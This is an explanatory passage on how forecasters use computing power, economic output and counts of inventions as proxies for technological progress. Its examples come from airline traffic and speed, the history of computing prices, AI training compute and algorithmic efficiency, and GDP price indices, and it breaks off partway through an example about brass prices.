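# Computing power, economic output and counts of inventions as measures of technological progress for forecasting

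## What is a proxy for technological progress, and how does it yield a forecast?

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict what machines and methods will be able to do, and when. Governments have funded it for decades. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) describes *Toward New Horizons*, a 1945 report for the US Army Air Forces that surveyed the technology developed during the Second World War and suggested what research should follow. A common method is to plot some quantity over past years, fit a curve to the points and extend the curve. But nobody has a direct measure of technological progress to plot.

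There is no common unit for adding up a jet engine, a vaccine and a spreadsheet program. Economists face a similar problem when they measure productivity, the output that a producer gets from its inputs. Diewert and Fox (2019) point out in *Productivity Indexes and National Statistics* that the level of productivity depends on the units chosen for outputs and inputs, so levels are comparable only between producers who make much the same things from much the same inputs. Growth rates avoid this problem because the units cancel. If a steel mill gets 2% more from its inputs this year and a bakery gets 3% more, we can compare their growth rates but not their productivity levels. Forecasts of technology therefore rely heavily on growth rates.

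A proxy is a measurable quantity that forecasters use in place of one nobody can measure directly. The target is the event or level of ability that the forecast is about, and the threshold is the value of the proxy at which the forecaster expects the target to arrive. Suppose someone in 1960 wanted to know when ordinary American families would start taking holidays overseas. No yearly series tracked how close the country was to that, but there were figures for the price of air travel per mile. The forecaster might have guessed that families would go once a return ticket cost less than two weeks' wages. The target is then the overseas family holiday, the proxy is the price per mile (corrected for inflation), and the threshold is the price per mile at which a return ticket costs two weeks' wages.

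Possible proxies for technological progress form a chain. Inputs (research money, researchers and computing power) lead to events, such as inventions and patents, which lead to results, first in the performance of machines and later in output and revenue. The economists Pakes and Griliches drew part of this chain as a diagram in which a "knowledge production function" turns past research spending, together with a random disturbance, into inventions. They included the disturbance because two laboratories with equal budgets do not produce equal numbers of inventions. The later stages are no easier to predict from the ones before them.

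A forecaster who uses an input, such as money or computing, has to assume that it will have its usual effect. Results are closer to what people care about, but they have many causes. For example, total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that the measured quantities of labour and capital do not explain. The World Bank's *Global Productivity* describes it as a common proxy for technological progress but notes that it may also reflect how firms and institutions work. The National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, regard cost-reducing technology as the main force behind rising productivity, but also list economies of scale, changes in the quality of resources and shifts of resources between industries.

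### Growth rates and the curves they make

A growth rate is the change over a period as a share of the starting value, so a series that goes from 100 to 105 in a year has grown by 5%. The doubling time is how long the series takes to double at that rate. According to the ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, world passenger air traffic has grown by 5.0% a year since 1995 and the world economy by 2.8%. Those rates imply doubling times of about 14 and 25 years.

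On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 10 to 100 is as long as the step from 100 to 1,000. A series that grows at a constant rate forms a straight line on this scale, and a forecaster can forecast future values by extending the line.

Growth at a constant rate is exponential. If a quantity starts at 100 and doubles every ten years, it reaches 200 in year 10, 400 in year 20 and 800 in year 30. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises with the level of the quantity. If the same quantity takes ten years to double the first time, five the next, then two and a half, and so on, it reaches 200 in year 10, 400 in year 15 and 800 in year 17.5. All further doublings occur before year 20, when the fitted curve goes to infinity. No real quantity can do that, so the pattern must break before then. Both series rise from 100 to 200 over the first ten years, however,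 so it would be hard to tell them apart using noisy data from that period.

### Extrapolation and link

A forecaster using a proxy first extrapolates it to find when it will reach the threshold, and then argues that the proxy will bring about the target. Some forecasts need only the extrapolation. *Technology Forecasting Methods*, a textbook chapter, calls a method "direct" if it projects a parameter of the technology itself, such as its functional capacity, without explicitly considering correlations. Forecasting how fast airliners will fly is an example. If the forecaster uses speed as a proxy for something else, such as how many people will travel, they must also argue for the link between the two.

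The time until the target is the number of doublings between the proxy's current value and the threshold, multiplied by the doubling time. If the threshold is eight times today's value and the proxy doubles every five years, the target is due in 15 years. If the doubling time turns out to be seven years, the extrapolation was wrong and the target comes six years late. If the doubling time is five years but the target requires 16 times today's value, the link between the proxy and the target was wrong and the target comes five years late.

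A misjudged threshold shifts the forecast less when the proxy grows faster. If the threshold is set ten times too low, the forecast date is about 18 years too early with a proxy that grows at 14% a year, and about 83 years too early with one that grows at 2.8%, like the world economy. The smaller error is probably part of the appeal of fast-growing proxies.

*World Air Travel Demand, 1950-1980* reports that world airline traffic, excluding the Soviet Union, grew from 17.4 billion passenger-miles in 1950 to 237.4 billion in 1970, or 14% a year. Extending that trend to 2024 would have given a forecast of roughly 440 trillion passenger-kilometres. ICAO's *Presentation of 2024 Air Transport Statistical Results* gives the actual figure as 9.1 trillion, about a fiftieth of that. Nothing in the twenty years of steady growth indicated that the rate would fall by more than half.

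The error in the link between proxy and target is easier to see when economic output is the proxy for air travel. *Long-Term Air Transport Passenger Demand Projections* (2026), from the airlines' trade association, IATA, uses scenarios for the world economy to project air travel to 2050. Output and air travel moved closely together from 1990 to 2019, but the covid pandemic then broke the relationship, according to ATC News' *The Long-Term Trends in Global GDP-RPK Growth*, a reprint of IATA's analysis. IATA's *World Air Transport Statistics* (2021) reports that world output fell 3.6% in 2020 while passenger-kilometres fell 65.9%, so even a perfect forecast of output would have been almost no help in predicting air traffic that year.

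### What a good proxy needs

A proxy's unit should mean the same thing at the start and end of the record. A passenger-kilometre does, but a dollar does only after correction for inflation, and a patent may not. Griliches (1990), in *Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators*, attributed the fall in US patents granted during the 1970s to tight budgets at the Patent Office. He interpreted the longer decline in patents per dollar of research as a change in what the data meant rather than a sign that research was yielding less.

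A proxy should have a stable link to the target. This is the hardest requirement to check, since the link may hold for thirty years and then fail in one, as it did in 2020. A long record helps because it covers more of the conditions under which the link might fail, but the record of world passenger-kilometres goes back only to about 1950. Long records can also contain mistakes. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Air Carrier Profile*, an official table of US airline data from 1960 to 2005, lists domestic traffic in 1990 as 34.9 billion passenger-miles, but lists 327 billion for the major carriers alone. The domestic figure is missing a digit, and anyone who fitted a trend line to that row without checking the numbers would get the wrong trend.

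Figures should also be available promptly. In the same table, the average fare for 2005 is missing and many of the 2004 entries are revisions. A forecaster at the time would therefore have worked with provisional numbers for the years that matter most in judging whether a trend has changed.

The last requirement is resistance to manipulation. People who know that others are watching a number may try to improve the number rather than the technology it stands for. The transatlantic speed records collected by the research project AI Impacts are a mild example. From 1841 to 1909 the records come from the Blue Riband, an unofficial honour for the fastest passenger liner in regular service, and they show frequent, mostly small improvements. Later, when aircraft held the record and fewer people seem to have been chasing it, it moved in bigger jumps. AI Impacts takes this as weak support for the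 hypothesis that sudden jumps are more common in measures that receive less attention, and suggests in passing that more effort may have gone into crossing speed while the prize was sought after. The liner records may therefore reflect how much the companies wanted the prize as well as how good their engines were, even though the companies were not cheating.

### Passenger aviation since 1960

Cruising speed is the obvious measure of an airliner, and by that measure airliners have hardly improved since the 1960s. In MIT School of Engineering's *Why hasn’t commercial air travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?*, the aeronautics professor Mark Drela explains why airliners of 2009, at 480 to 510 knots, cruised more slowly than the Boeing 707 of the 1960s, at 525 knots. The Geography of Transport Systems, a reference work, gives a lower speed for the 707, 897 km/h (484 knots), and 902 km/h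 for the Boeing 787-8 of 2012. It also lists the Airbus A380 at 1,050 km/h, which looks like a maximum speed rather than a cruising speed. Depending on the source, then, airliners have either slowed a little since the 707 or gained 5 km/h in 54 years.

The average speed of aircraft in service behaved quite differently, at least at first. Miles flown divided by hours flown, from the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' table, comes to 243 mph in 1960, 416 in 1970 and 415 in 2005. The 707 had entered service in 1958, so most of the rise in the 1960s must be the spread of jets through the fleet, and not any advance in the fastest airliner on sale. Growth rates worked out from the same table differ a good deal from one measure to the next:

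| Average yearly change, US airlines | 1960–1970 | 1970–2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed of aircraft in service | +5.5% | 0.0% |
| Passenger-miles flown | +14.0% | +4.9% |
| Operating revenue, current dollars | +12.4% | +7.7% |
| Domestic fare per passenger-mile, current cents | −0.1% | +1.8% (to 2004) |

A forecaster who extended the speed trend in 1970 would have had the average American airliner breaking the sound barrier before 1980.

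Speed stopped rising because airlines preferred to save fuel. According to Drela, flying faster burns more fuel per passenger-mile, and the wide-fronted "high-bypass" engines of later aircraft are most efficient at somewhat lower speeds. A university study reported by Fortune (2025) found that flying about 15% slower could still cut fuel burn by 5 to 7%. While speed was flat, engineers were improving fuel efficiency. ICCT, a research organisation that studies transport emissions, found that the fuel efficiency of new passenger aircraft roughly doubled between 1960 and 2008, though unevenly.

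That progress led to lower costs. IATA's *Declines in unit cost and yield expected to continue in 2023* (2023) reports that over five decades, after inflation, the cost per unit of carrying capacity fell by a factor of more than four, and the yield, which is the revenue from each tonne carried one kilometre, fell by a factor of nearly six. These figures combine passengers and cargo, so they only approximate a cost per passenger-kilometre. The domestic fare in the table above rises because it is not adjusted for inflation; after adjustment, it falls steeply. Even the adjusted figures do not measure technology alone, since IATA attributes part of the decline to deregulation, starting with the 1978 US act that ended government control of fares and routes.

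Airline revenue is an unreliable proxy for progress in aviation because it can change when the technology doesn't. US airline revenue grew 43-fold between 1960 and 2005, from $2.9 billion to $123 billion, while passenger-miles grew about 20-fold. IATA's industry statistics show world airline revenue falling 54% in 2020, when airlines parked the same aircraft they had been flying. For 2026, IATA (2026) expects revenue to rise 9.4% to $1.165 trillion on only 2.1% more traffic, because airlines are raising fares to recover part of a jump in jet fuel prices. Revenue has risen even though, according to the same report, fuel efficiency stopped improving in 2024 and 2025 for the first time in the industry's history, because of a shortage of new aircraft.

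A count of firsts gives yet another answer, which depends on which firsts are included. AI Impacts found seven occasions on which the speed record for crossing the Atlantic jumped by more than ten years' worth of earlier progress. Only two fall after 1960: Concorde in 1973 and the SR-71, an American spy plane, in 1974. The official airspeed records in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* rose by an average of 129 mph a year from 1956 to 1965, and the list ends in 1976. By this measure, progress in aviation stopped half a century ago. Including firsts in size and range extends the list into this century, with the 555-seat A380 in 2007 and the 787, which flies routes of more than 17 hours on engines with six times the thrust of the 707's, according to IEEE Spectrum's *60 Years Ago This Month*.

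People at the time expected speed to keep rising. In May 1961 Aviation Week (1961) counted at least eight designs for supersonic airliners in the United States, Britain and France, with airline service due in the early 1970s. As an extrapolation of what engineers could build, this was only a few years off, since Concorde carried passengers from 1976. But supersonic flight did not become ordinary air travel. Many countries banned it over their land because of the sonic boom, and Concorde served a small, expensive market until 2003. A forecaster who had followed cost per mile would not have predicted Concorde, but would have predicted much more accurately who would be flying.

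## What does computing power measure, and does more of it bring better results?

"Computing power" can mean the number of transistors on a chip, the operations a machine performs per second, the operations a dollar buys, or the total operations used to train an AI model. These measures have diverged over time. Similarly, airliners became much cheaper to run without getting faster.

Moore's law describes growth in the number of transistors, which are tiny electronic switches, that fit on a chip. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, observed in 1965 that the number had doubled every year, and in 1975 he lowered his forecast for its growth. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) gives the later doubling time as 18 months, while *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) gives it as about two years. Over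 twenty years, the number of transistors would grow roughly ten-thousandfold at the first rate and a thousandfold at the second.

Computer performance can grow faster or slower than the number of transistors. Nordhaus found that from 1982 to 2001 performance rose 18% a year faster than Moore's law implied. In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) found that processors have improved more slowly than Moore's law since 1998. This contrast between the two findings holds whichever doubling time one uses for Moore's law.

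The number of operations a chip can perform per second depends on heat as well as on transistors. Until about 2004, a chip's power consumption depended on its area and not on its number of transistors, which engineers call Dennard scaling, so manufacturers could double the transistors on a chip of the same size without increasing its power consumption. When this pattern ended, clock speeds stalled, and manufacturers put several processors, or cores, on each chip instead. Extra cores help with work that divides into independent pieces, but do little for a long calculation in which each step depends on the result of the previous one.

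The fastest machine can also be poor value. IBM's Blue Horizon supercomputer had a list price of $50 million in 2002, and Nordhaus estimated that it cost about 34 times as much per unit of speed as a 2004 Dell personal computer. Forecasters who want to know when a given amount of computing will become affordable therefore use the price-performance of computing, which is the number of operations that a fixed sum buys, adjusted for inflation. Some set that amount at an estimate of the human brain's computing power.

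Training compute is a total for one project, while the other three quantities describe machines. It is roughly the size of the model multiplied by the amount of data and the number of passes through the data. A company can raise it by using better chips, using more chips or running them for longer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, reported in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that the compute used in the largest training runs had been growing about fivefold a year. The price-performance of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do much of this work, improved by only about 21% a year between 2015 and 2022 on Coyle and Hampton's figures. Most of the growth in training compute therefore probably came from bigger budgets, which cannot grow at that pace for long.

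### From hand calculation to modern machines

Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, wanted to compare modern computers with people calculating on paper. He collected prices and performance figures for 253 devices and set the speed of hand calculation at one unit. A person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds has about one unit of computing power.

No single test suits both a clerk and a modern computer, so Nordhaus linked several. For machines up to about 1944 he used the time they took to add, since nearly all commercial machines did nothing else. For early computers he used formulas that combine speed with memory and word length, the number of digits a machine handles at once. For recent computers he used benchmarks, which time a machine on a standard set of programs. One of the formulas comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec:

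computing power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length ÷ 2] ÷ [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) ÷ 8]

The top line represents the information that one operation handles. The bottom line is the average time per operation for a machine that does seven additions for every multiplication. For the person described above, that average is about 16 seconds.

The evidence for the early years is thin. One source is a 1909 publication by Burroughs, a maker of adding machines, in which a clerk took nine minutes to add figures by hand and a minute and a half with a Burroughs machine. Another is a 1946 contest in Tokyo between the US Army's best electric calculator operator in Japan and a Japanese abacus champion. The abacus champion won four of the five events. He was about four and a half times as fast as someone working on paper, but the lowest grade of the Japanese abacus examination required only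 about 10% more speed than working on paper.

From 1850 to 2006, Nordhaus estimates, computing improved about 2 trillion times in speed, 7 trillion times in operations per dollar and 73 trillion times in operations per hour's wages. (His abstract gives the range as 1.7 to 76 trillion.) Almost all of the gain came after the Second World War. The mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were perhaps ten times as fast as a skilled clerk, and progress up to then had averaged around 3% a year, which is probably close to the rate for the whole economy. Nordhaus tested for a structural break, a lasting change in the growth rate of a series, and the best-fitting year was 1944, though the data cannot separate it from the years on either side. From 1945 performance per dollar rose by an average of about 57% a year. (This rate and the others from Nordhaus below are ordinary yearly changes, converted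 from the logarithmic rates he uses.)

A forecaster in 1940 with excellent records of calculating machines would have had no hint that growth would speed up after the war. A single trend line through the whole period gives growth of about 21% a year, which is far too high for the years before the war and far too low for the years after it.

An index that chains together different tests could drift away from what it is supposed to measure, so Nordhaus checked it directly. A colleague had a Dell computer do 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. By that test the computer was 470 billion times as powerful as a person, compared with 410 billion times on the chained index. The 15% gap is small for an index that links tests across a century, although the check covers only addition and multiplication.

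The figures from before 1945 are much less reliable. Nordhaus found data on 32 technologies from before 1940 and considered 12 of them reasonably reliable, and estimates for the same early machine differ by up to a factor of three. An error of that size hardly matters when measuring a trillions-fold improvement, but on a logarithmic scale it is nearly half of the tenfold gain before the war.

Computer prices fall much more slowly in official statistics than in Nordhaus's estimates. The US government's price index for personal computers fell about 25% a year after inflation from 1990 to 2004, while Nordhaus's price of computing power fell about 44% a year from 1990 to 2002. Over ten years, the first rate would reduce the price of $1,000 worth of computing to $57, and the second would reduce it to $3.

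Nordhaus gives two reasons for the gap. The first is that official indexes track the prices of components and features. One formula that US statisticians used for desktop computers included clock speed, memory, speakers and a DVD drive, but no test of how fast the machine did any job. The second is that people buy computers for more than computing. A Dell that cost $809 in late 2005 contained a processor worth $218, and the rest of the price covered disks, ports, software, a case and assembly. Nordhaus considers the second reason more important, but his own example suggests that its effect is small. Counting only the processor would have increased the average price fall over four decades only from about 36% to 38% a year.

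The official index is badly misleading for a forecaster who needs the price of an operation, though it may still be the right one for someone who wants the price of a computer.

### The slowdown since the mid-2010s

Coyle and Hampton, of the University of Cambridge, extended this kind of record to 2022. They matched scores from a widely used family of benchmarks to the prices of individual chips, recovering some of the prices from archived web pages. They estimated separate trends for three periods. The table gives their results for ordinary processors (CPUs) and GPUs, converted into yearly percentages. Their published figures are base-10 logarithms, so "1.4" means a fall of about 3%.

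| Average yearly fall in the cost of computing | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPUs, average of four benchmarks | 36% | 19% | 3% |
| CPUs, many whole-number tasks at once | 44% | 22% | 11% |
| GPUs (from 2006) | – | 28% | 17% |

The 3% figure depends heavily on one of the four benchmarks. On that benchmark, the speed of a single task with decimal numbers, computing became about 15% more expensive each year after 2015. On the other three, the price fell by an average of about 9% a year. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and other heavy users may have pushed up prices, and that chip shortages during the pandemic may have added to this. Price-performance, like airline revenue, can therefore change for reasons that have little to do with engineering. Progress was slower after 2015 than before it, but the data don't establish 2015 as the turning point, because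 Coyle and Hampton chose their break points in advance, partly to space them evenly.

How much the slowdown matters depends on which chips people use, and nobody has good figures for that. Coyle and Hampton combined CPUs and GPUs under several assumptions about how fast GPUs spread. Their combined cost of computing falls by 4% a year after 2015 if GPUs make up 5% of the total by the end of the period, and by 17% if they make up half.

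These differences have a large effect on forecasts. If a target requires computing to become a thousand times cheaper, that takes 12 years at Nordhaus's rate for the 1990s, 37 years at the GPU rate for 2015–2022, and more than 200 years at the average CPU rate.

### Computing power and performance in five fields

Cheaper operations are a useful proxy for technological progress only if performing more of them brings better results. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) tested this in five fields, in each case fitting a straight line to a measure of performance against the logarithm of computing power. The share explained is the proportion of the variation in performance that this line accounts for.

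| Field | Measure of performance | Data points | Change with ten times the computing | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 31 | +242 points | 88% |
| Go | Elo rating | 104 | +246 points | 49% |
| Weather prediction | Error in temperature, 3 to 7 days ahead | 18–22 | −0.30 to −0.36 °F | 73–94% |
| Protein folding | Match with the real structure, 0 to 100 | 5 | +6.7 points | 87% |
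| Oil exploration (BP) | Success rate of offshore exploratory wells | 33 | +43 percentage points | 85% |

An Elo rating is a score that rises and falls with a player's results against other rated players. The weather figures come from NOAA, the US weather agency. Its error in predicting temperatures three days ahead fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017.

The protein and oil results are less reliable than the others. Thompson and colleagues read about 200 papers from a protein-folding competition and found usable figures on computing for five of them. They had meant to study four oil companies but used only BP, because two of the others had too few data points and they did not trust the records of Chevron, where the success rate often jumped between 0 and 100% from one year to the next. They also removed a time trend from the BP data, because drilling gets harder as the easy sites run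 out, so the 85% applies only to the variation that remains.

A large share explained by computing power is also weaker evidence of a cause than it sounds, because computing power and performance both rose for decades, and any two series that rise steadily will fit each other well. Thompson and colleagues accept that such data would not normally establish a cause, and rely mainly on experiments by engineers in each field. NOAA, for example, can run a calculation for two hours instead of one to see whether a machine twice as fast would improve its forecasts. The researchers also point out that organisations have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on these machines, which would be strange if the machines did not help.

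These are good reasons to think that computing power improves results, but they do not show that it caused 88% of the improvement in chess. Programmers were improving their methods over the same years, and the fitted line includes in computing's share any improvement that rose in step with it. Thompson and colleagues mention a study which found that a modern chess program on an ordinary 1994 personal computer would have played at the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion. IBM needed a supercomputer that examined 200 million positions a second to beat him. In Go, a new search method brought a sudden improvement in 2006, and computing power explains only about half of the variation in results.

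The table also shows that steady progress needed exponential growth in computing, since each tenfold increase brought roughly the same improvement as the one before. In chess, this is because each extra move of looking ahead multiplies the work by ten if a player always has ten possible moves. Looking four moves ahead means examining 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means examining a million. In weather prediction, doubling the resolution in three dimensions takes eight times the computing. Results improved steadily because computing power grew by 38% a year in chess, 95% in Go and about 50% in weather prediction. Thompson and colleagues expect progress to slow if that growth slows, since organisations would have to pay for exponentially more computing without the help of falling prices.

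Whether the gains count as linear depends on the unit, however. Elo is a logarithmic scale, on which 400 extra points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by ten. Ten times the computing therefore multiplies a chess program's odds by about four. Chess programs gained 37.6 points a year on average, which is steady linear progress in rating points but exponential progress in odds, since their odds against a fixed opponent doubled about every three years.

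The share of variation explained is a poor guide to how far off a forecast's dates are likely to be. Chess programs typically lay about 180 points from the fitted line and Go programs about 400, but computing power grew much faster in Go, so the typical error in both games corresponds to a little over five years of progress. A forecaster who had predicted computing power perfectly and already knew the right line would still have been about five years off for a typical program.

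### Computing compared with papers, patents and benchmarks

Douglas and Verstyuk studied AI research as a whole over five decades. They estimated the total computing power in use in the United States from investment in computers, the price per operation and how fast equipment loses value. They compared this with the number of AI papers and patents published each year and with benchmark performance. Since individual benchmarks go out of date, they also built an index from 8,858 combinations of task and dataset. The index rises both when a program improves on an earlier result and when researchers introduce a new benchmark, so some of its growth comes from new tests rather than better performance.

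Computing power doubled about every two years, and the benchmark measures, including chess, doubled about every two and a half to three. Papers and patents doubled only every ten years. Someone extending these trends from January 2025 would have expected AI to double by early 2027 based on computing power, by around the end of 2027 based on the benchmarks, or by 2035 based on papers and patents.

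To explain the gap between two years and ten, Douglas and Verstyuk use a production function, a formula that economists use to relate inputs to output:

output = A × (computing power)^0.2 × (researchers)^0.8

Here A stands for the productivity of research. Under this formula, doubling computing power while everything else stays the same raises output by only 15%, and it takes five doublings, or ten years, to double output. Douglas and Verstyuk did not choose the 0.2 to fit the curve. They took it from US accounts, in which about 80% of the value added by research and development firms goes to employees. (In standard theory, an input's share of income equals its exponent.)

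This explanation gives exactly a five-to-one ratio only if the number of researchers stays constant. If the number grows, papers and patents should double in less than ten years. The formula also does not explain why benchmark performance grew three or four times as fast as the number of papers. Douglas and Verstyuk offer two possible reasons. More efficient algorithms may raise benchmark scores more than the number of papers. AI may also have taken a growing share of all computing, whereas their estimate assumes a constant share. In support of the second reason, they note that the revenue of Nvidia, the leading GPU maker, equaled 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18% in 2022.

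### Algorithms and effective compute

Better algorithms reach the same result with fewer operations, but raw training compute does not measure this improvement. Effective compute is training compute adjusted upward for better algorithms, so that models with equal effective compute have equal ability. If a new method halves the operations needed to train a model of a given ability, a company that adopts it on the same budget doubles its effective compute, while its raw training compute stays the same.

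*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes two ways to observe such gains: measuring how much the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls, or how much ability rises with training compute held fixed. Both require a scale of ability, so effective compute cannot be a more reliable measure than the tests used to build that scale.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that language-model algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5 times as efficient each year. Raw training compute grew about ten-million-fold over roughly the same decade. On these figures, algorithms supplied more than a third of the growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) derives a similar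 rate, about 3.5 times a year, starting from the length of the tasks that AI models can complete. However, one step in the calculation uses only two families of models, and the paper advises caution about applying the result more widely.

Gundlach and colleagues doubt that the factor of 22,000 reflects steady invention. They took a small language model, removed recent improvements one at a time and measured how much more computing the model then needed. The gains they measured totaled less than a factor of ten, and other innovations in the literature added less than another factor of ten. The improvements overlapped, so together they gave a factor of 7.9, while multiplying their separate gains predicted 21.7.

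The largest gains came from changes whose value depends on scale. Around 2017 researchers began to replace an older design of neural network, the LSTM, with a new one, the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues found in experiments that the transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computing to reach a modest level of accuracy, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. They then extended this pattern to the computing budgets of 2023 and added a second change, a better rule for dividing computing between model size and data. They attribute 88% of the gains they can account for to these two changes. This is a long extrapolation, since the largest model they trained had about 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network.

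If the gains from better algorithms grow with the computing budget, effective compute depends on which older algorithm is used as the baseline. A company that switched to transformers in 2018 and then only increased its computing budget would appear to make algorithmic progress every year when measured against the LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grows with the budget. It would show no progress when measured against an early transformer. Many forecasts also extend training compute and algorithmic progress as separate trends and multiply them, which risks counting the same growth twice. If much of the algorithmic progress came from using more computing, a slowdown in training compute will also slow algorithmic progress.

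### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI's GPT models used to be simple to forecast. Each generation had been about a hundred times larger than the one before, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations for its main phase of training. But Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. GPT-5 was still better at many useful tasks, including programming.

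Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI changed where it spent its computing. The main phase, pre-training, teaches a model to predict text. Post-training then improves the model's behaviour on particular kinds of task. Developers used to spend about a hundred times as much computing on pre-training as on post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found post-training methods for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before they answer. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, these methods allowed developers to cut pre-training about tenfold without loss of performance. In its illustration, a model that would have needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training needs only $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more time, data and experiments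 than it could manage under competitive pressure.

Ranking the two models by training compute would have put them in the wrong order. In the two and a half years after GPT-4 came out, the biggest models were often not the best ones. Most leading models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, even though the largest training runs were growing fivefold a year. This makes it harder to defend the idea that training compute alone determines what a model can do. It is also becoming less clear what should count as training compute. Epoch AI asks, for example, whether the computing behind a large model should count towards a smaller model trained on data the large one generated.

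The break in the trend may be temporary. Post-training could grow quickly because it started as a tiny share of total training compute. Once it makes up a large share, tripling it takes nearly as much compute as tripling the whole budget. Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that this point was probably not much more than a year away, and that training compute would then start to grow again.

GPT-5 also looks less anomalous when more of the computing behind it is counted. The estimate covers only the final training run, and according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments. Epoch AI cites projections that the company's spending on computing for research and development would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI therefore probably used more computing in total to develop GPT-5 than it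 did for GPT-4.5. A forecaster who tracked total research computing would have been right to expect a better model.

### How well can anyone measure computing?

The usual reply to these objections is that every other input is harder to measure. Gundlach and colleagues, despite their doubts about algorithms, describe the growth of computing as "relatively straightforward to measure". An addition is the same operation today as it was in 1950, and Nordhaus points out that one can time it directly, without converting money values from different years. By contrast, a critic cited by Gundlach and colleagues argues that the 22,000-fold estimate for algorithms may be about ten times too high. To count researchers, Douglas and Verstyuk had to use the number of computer scientists and systems analysts in the United States, most of whom presumably do not work on AI.

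The reply is strong for hardware on sale, though even there the measured rate of improvement depends on the benchmark. Nordhaus compared two tests on the same 30 personal computers over the same eleven months. One showed performance per dollar improving by 46% a year and the other by 27%, and the publishers of the tests could not explain the difference.

The evidence is weaker on how much computing people use than on what it costs. Only about one in forty of the protein-folding papers gave usable figures, and Douglas and Verstyuk had no direct data on how much of the country's computing went to AI. The figures for GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 are outside estimates, and Epoch AI describes the exact numbers as uncertain. A forecaster can therefore estimate fairly well what 10^27 operations will cost in a given year, but has much less evidence for predicting who will buy them and how they will be used.

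## What does economic output reveal about technology, and what does it miss?

Economic output measures a later effect of technological progress than computing power does. It covers everything people pay for, whatever technology is used to produce it, so a forecaster who uses it needs fewer assumptions about whether progress in one field matters to the rest. But it combines things as different as computers, haircuts and rents into a single total, and how much a new technology adds to that total depends largely on the method of combining them.

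### From spending to real output

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. One way to calculate it is to add up spending:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Statisticians subtract imports because the other items include goods made abroad.

This total rises whenever prices rise, so statisticians correct it for inflation. They sort spending into categories, divide the spending in each category by a price index for that category, and combine the results into real GDP. If spending on shoes rises 5% and the shoe price index rises 3%, the real output of shoes is estimated to have grown by about 2%. If shoe prices actually rose only 1%, output grew by about 4%, and the official figure misses half the growth.

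Combining the quantities also requires prices as weights. In *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, Wentworth describes an economy that makes only apples and brass. People start by buying three units of each at $1 a unit. A new technique then cuts the price of brass to 10 cents, and people buy 15 units of it, while the price and quantity of apples stay the same. Output triples from $6 to $18 at the old prices, but grows only 36%, from $3.30 to $4.50, at the new ones.

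Chaining is a compromise between the two. Statisticians compare each year only with the one before, using the prices of both years, and multiply the yearly growth factors together. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US accounts, switched to this method in 1996. For each pair of years, its formula calculates two growth factors, one using each year's prices, and takes the square root of their product, which here gives growth of 102%.

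### The price of light

Chaining does not help if the price indices are wrong, and they are most likely to be wrong about new products. The BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* discusses an index for the cost of a long journey, which might switch from ship fares to air fares once most passengers fly. If travellers willingly pay double because flying is faster and more convenient, it makes little sense to record that the cost of the journey has doubled.

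One alternative is to treat the whole price difference as a difference in quality, but this can hide a fall in price. Suppose an oil lamp costs twice as much per hour as a candle and gives ten times as much light. An index that follows candle prices up to the switch to lamps, and lamp prices afterwards, shows no change at the switch, although the price of light has fallen by 80%.

Nordhaus, the economist who compared computers with people calculating by hand, avoided the problem by pricing light itself. He used light meters to measure the output of wood fires and oil lamps in lumen-hours. A candle gives off 13 lumens, so 1,000 lumen-hours is about 77 hours of candlelight. Our World in Data's *Hours of work required to produce 1,000 lumen-hours* (2019) presents his series, which runs from 100,000 BCE to 1992. Because the price is in hours of work, he did not have to compare currencies across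 centuries.

According to AIER, an American economic research institute, the efficiency of lighting rose about 900-fold between 1800 and 1992, or about 3.6% a year. An index that tracked only the price of fuel or electricity would have missed all of this gain. Lighting is an unusually easy case because its output can be measured in lumens, and smartphones have no comparable unit.

### Goods that become very cheap

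Wentworth thinks that GDP would understate technological progress even if every price were accurate. US real GDP has grown only about sixfold since 1960, but he guesses that the equivalent of a laptop, a smartphone or an internet connection would have cost at least a hundred times an average person's annual income that year, if anyone could have supplied it at all. He argues that GDP understates such gains because goods count for less in the calculation as they become cheap, so measured growth mostly reflects the goods that technology has changed least.

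His main example uses fixed prices, but he reports that chaining leads to a similar conclusion over long periods. Extending his example shows why. Suppose brass becomes ten times cheaper in each of three years, and people buy five times as much of it each time:

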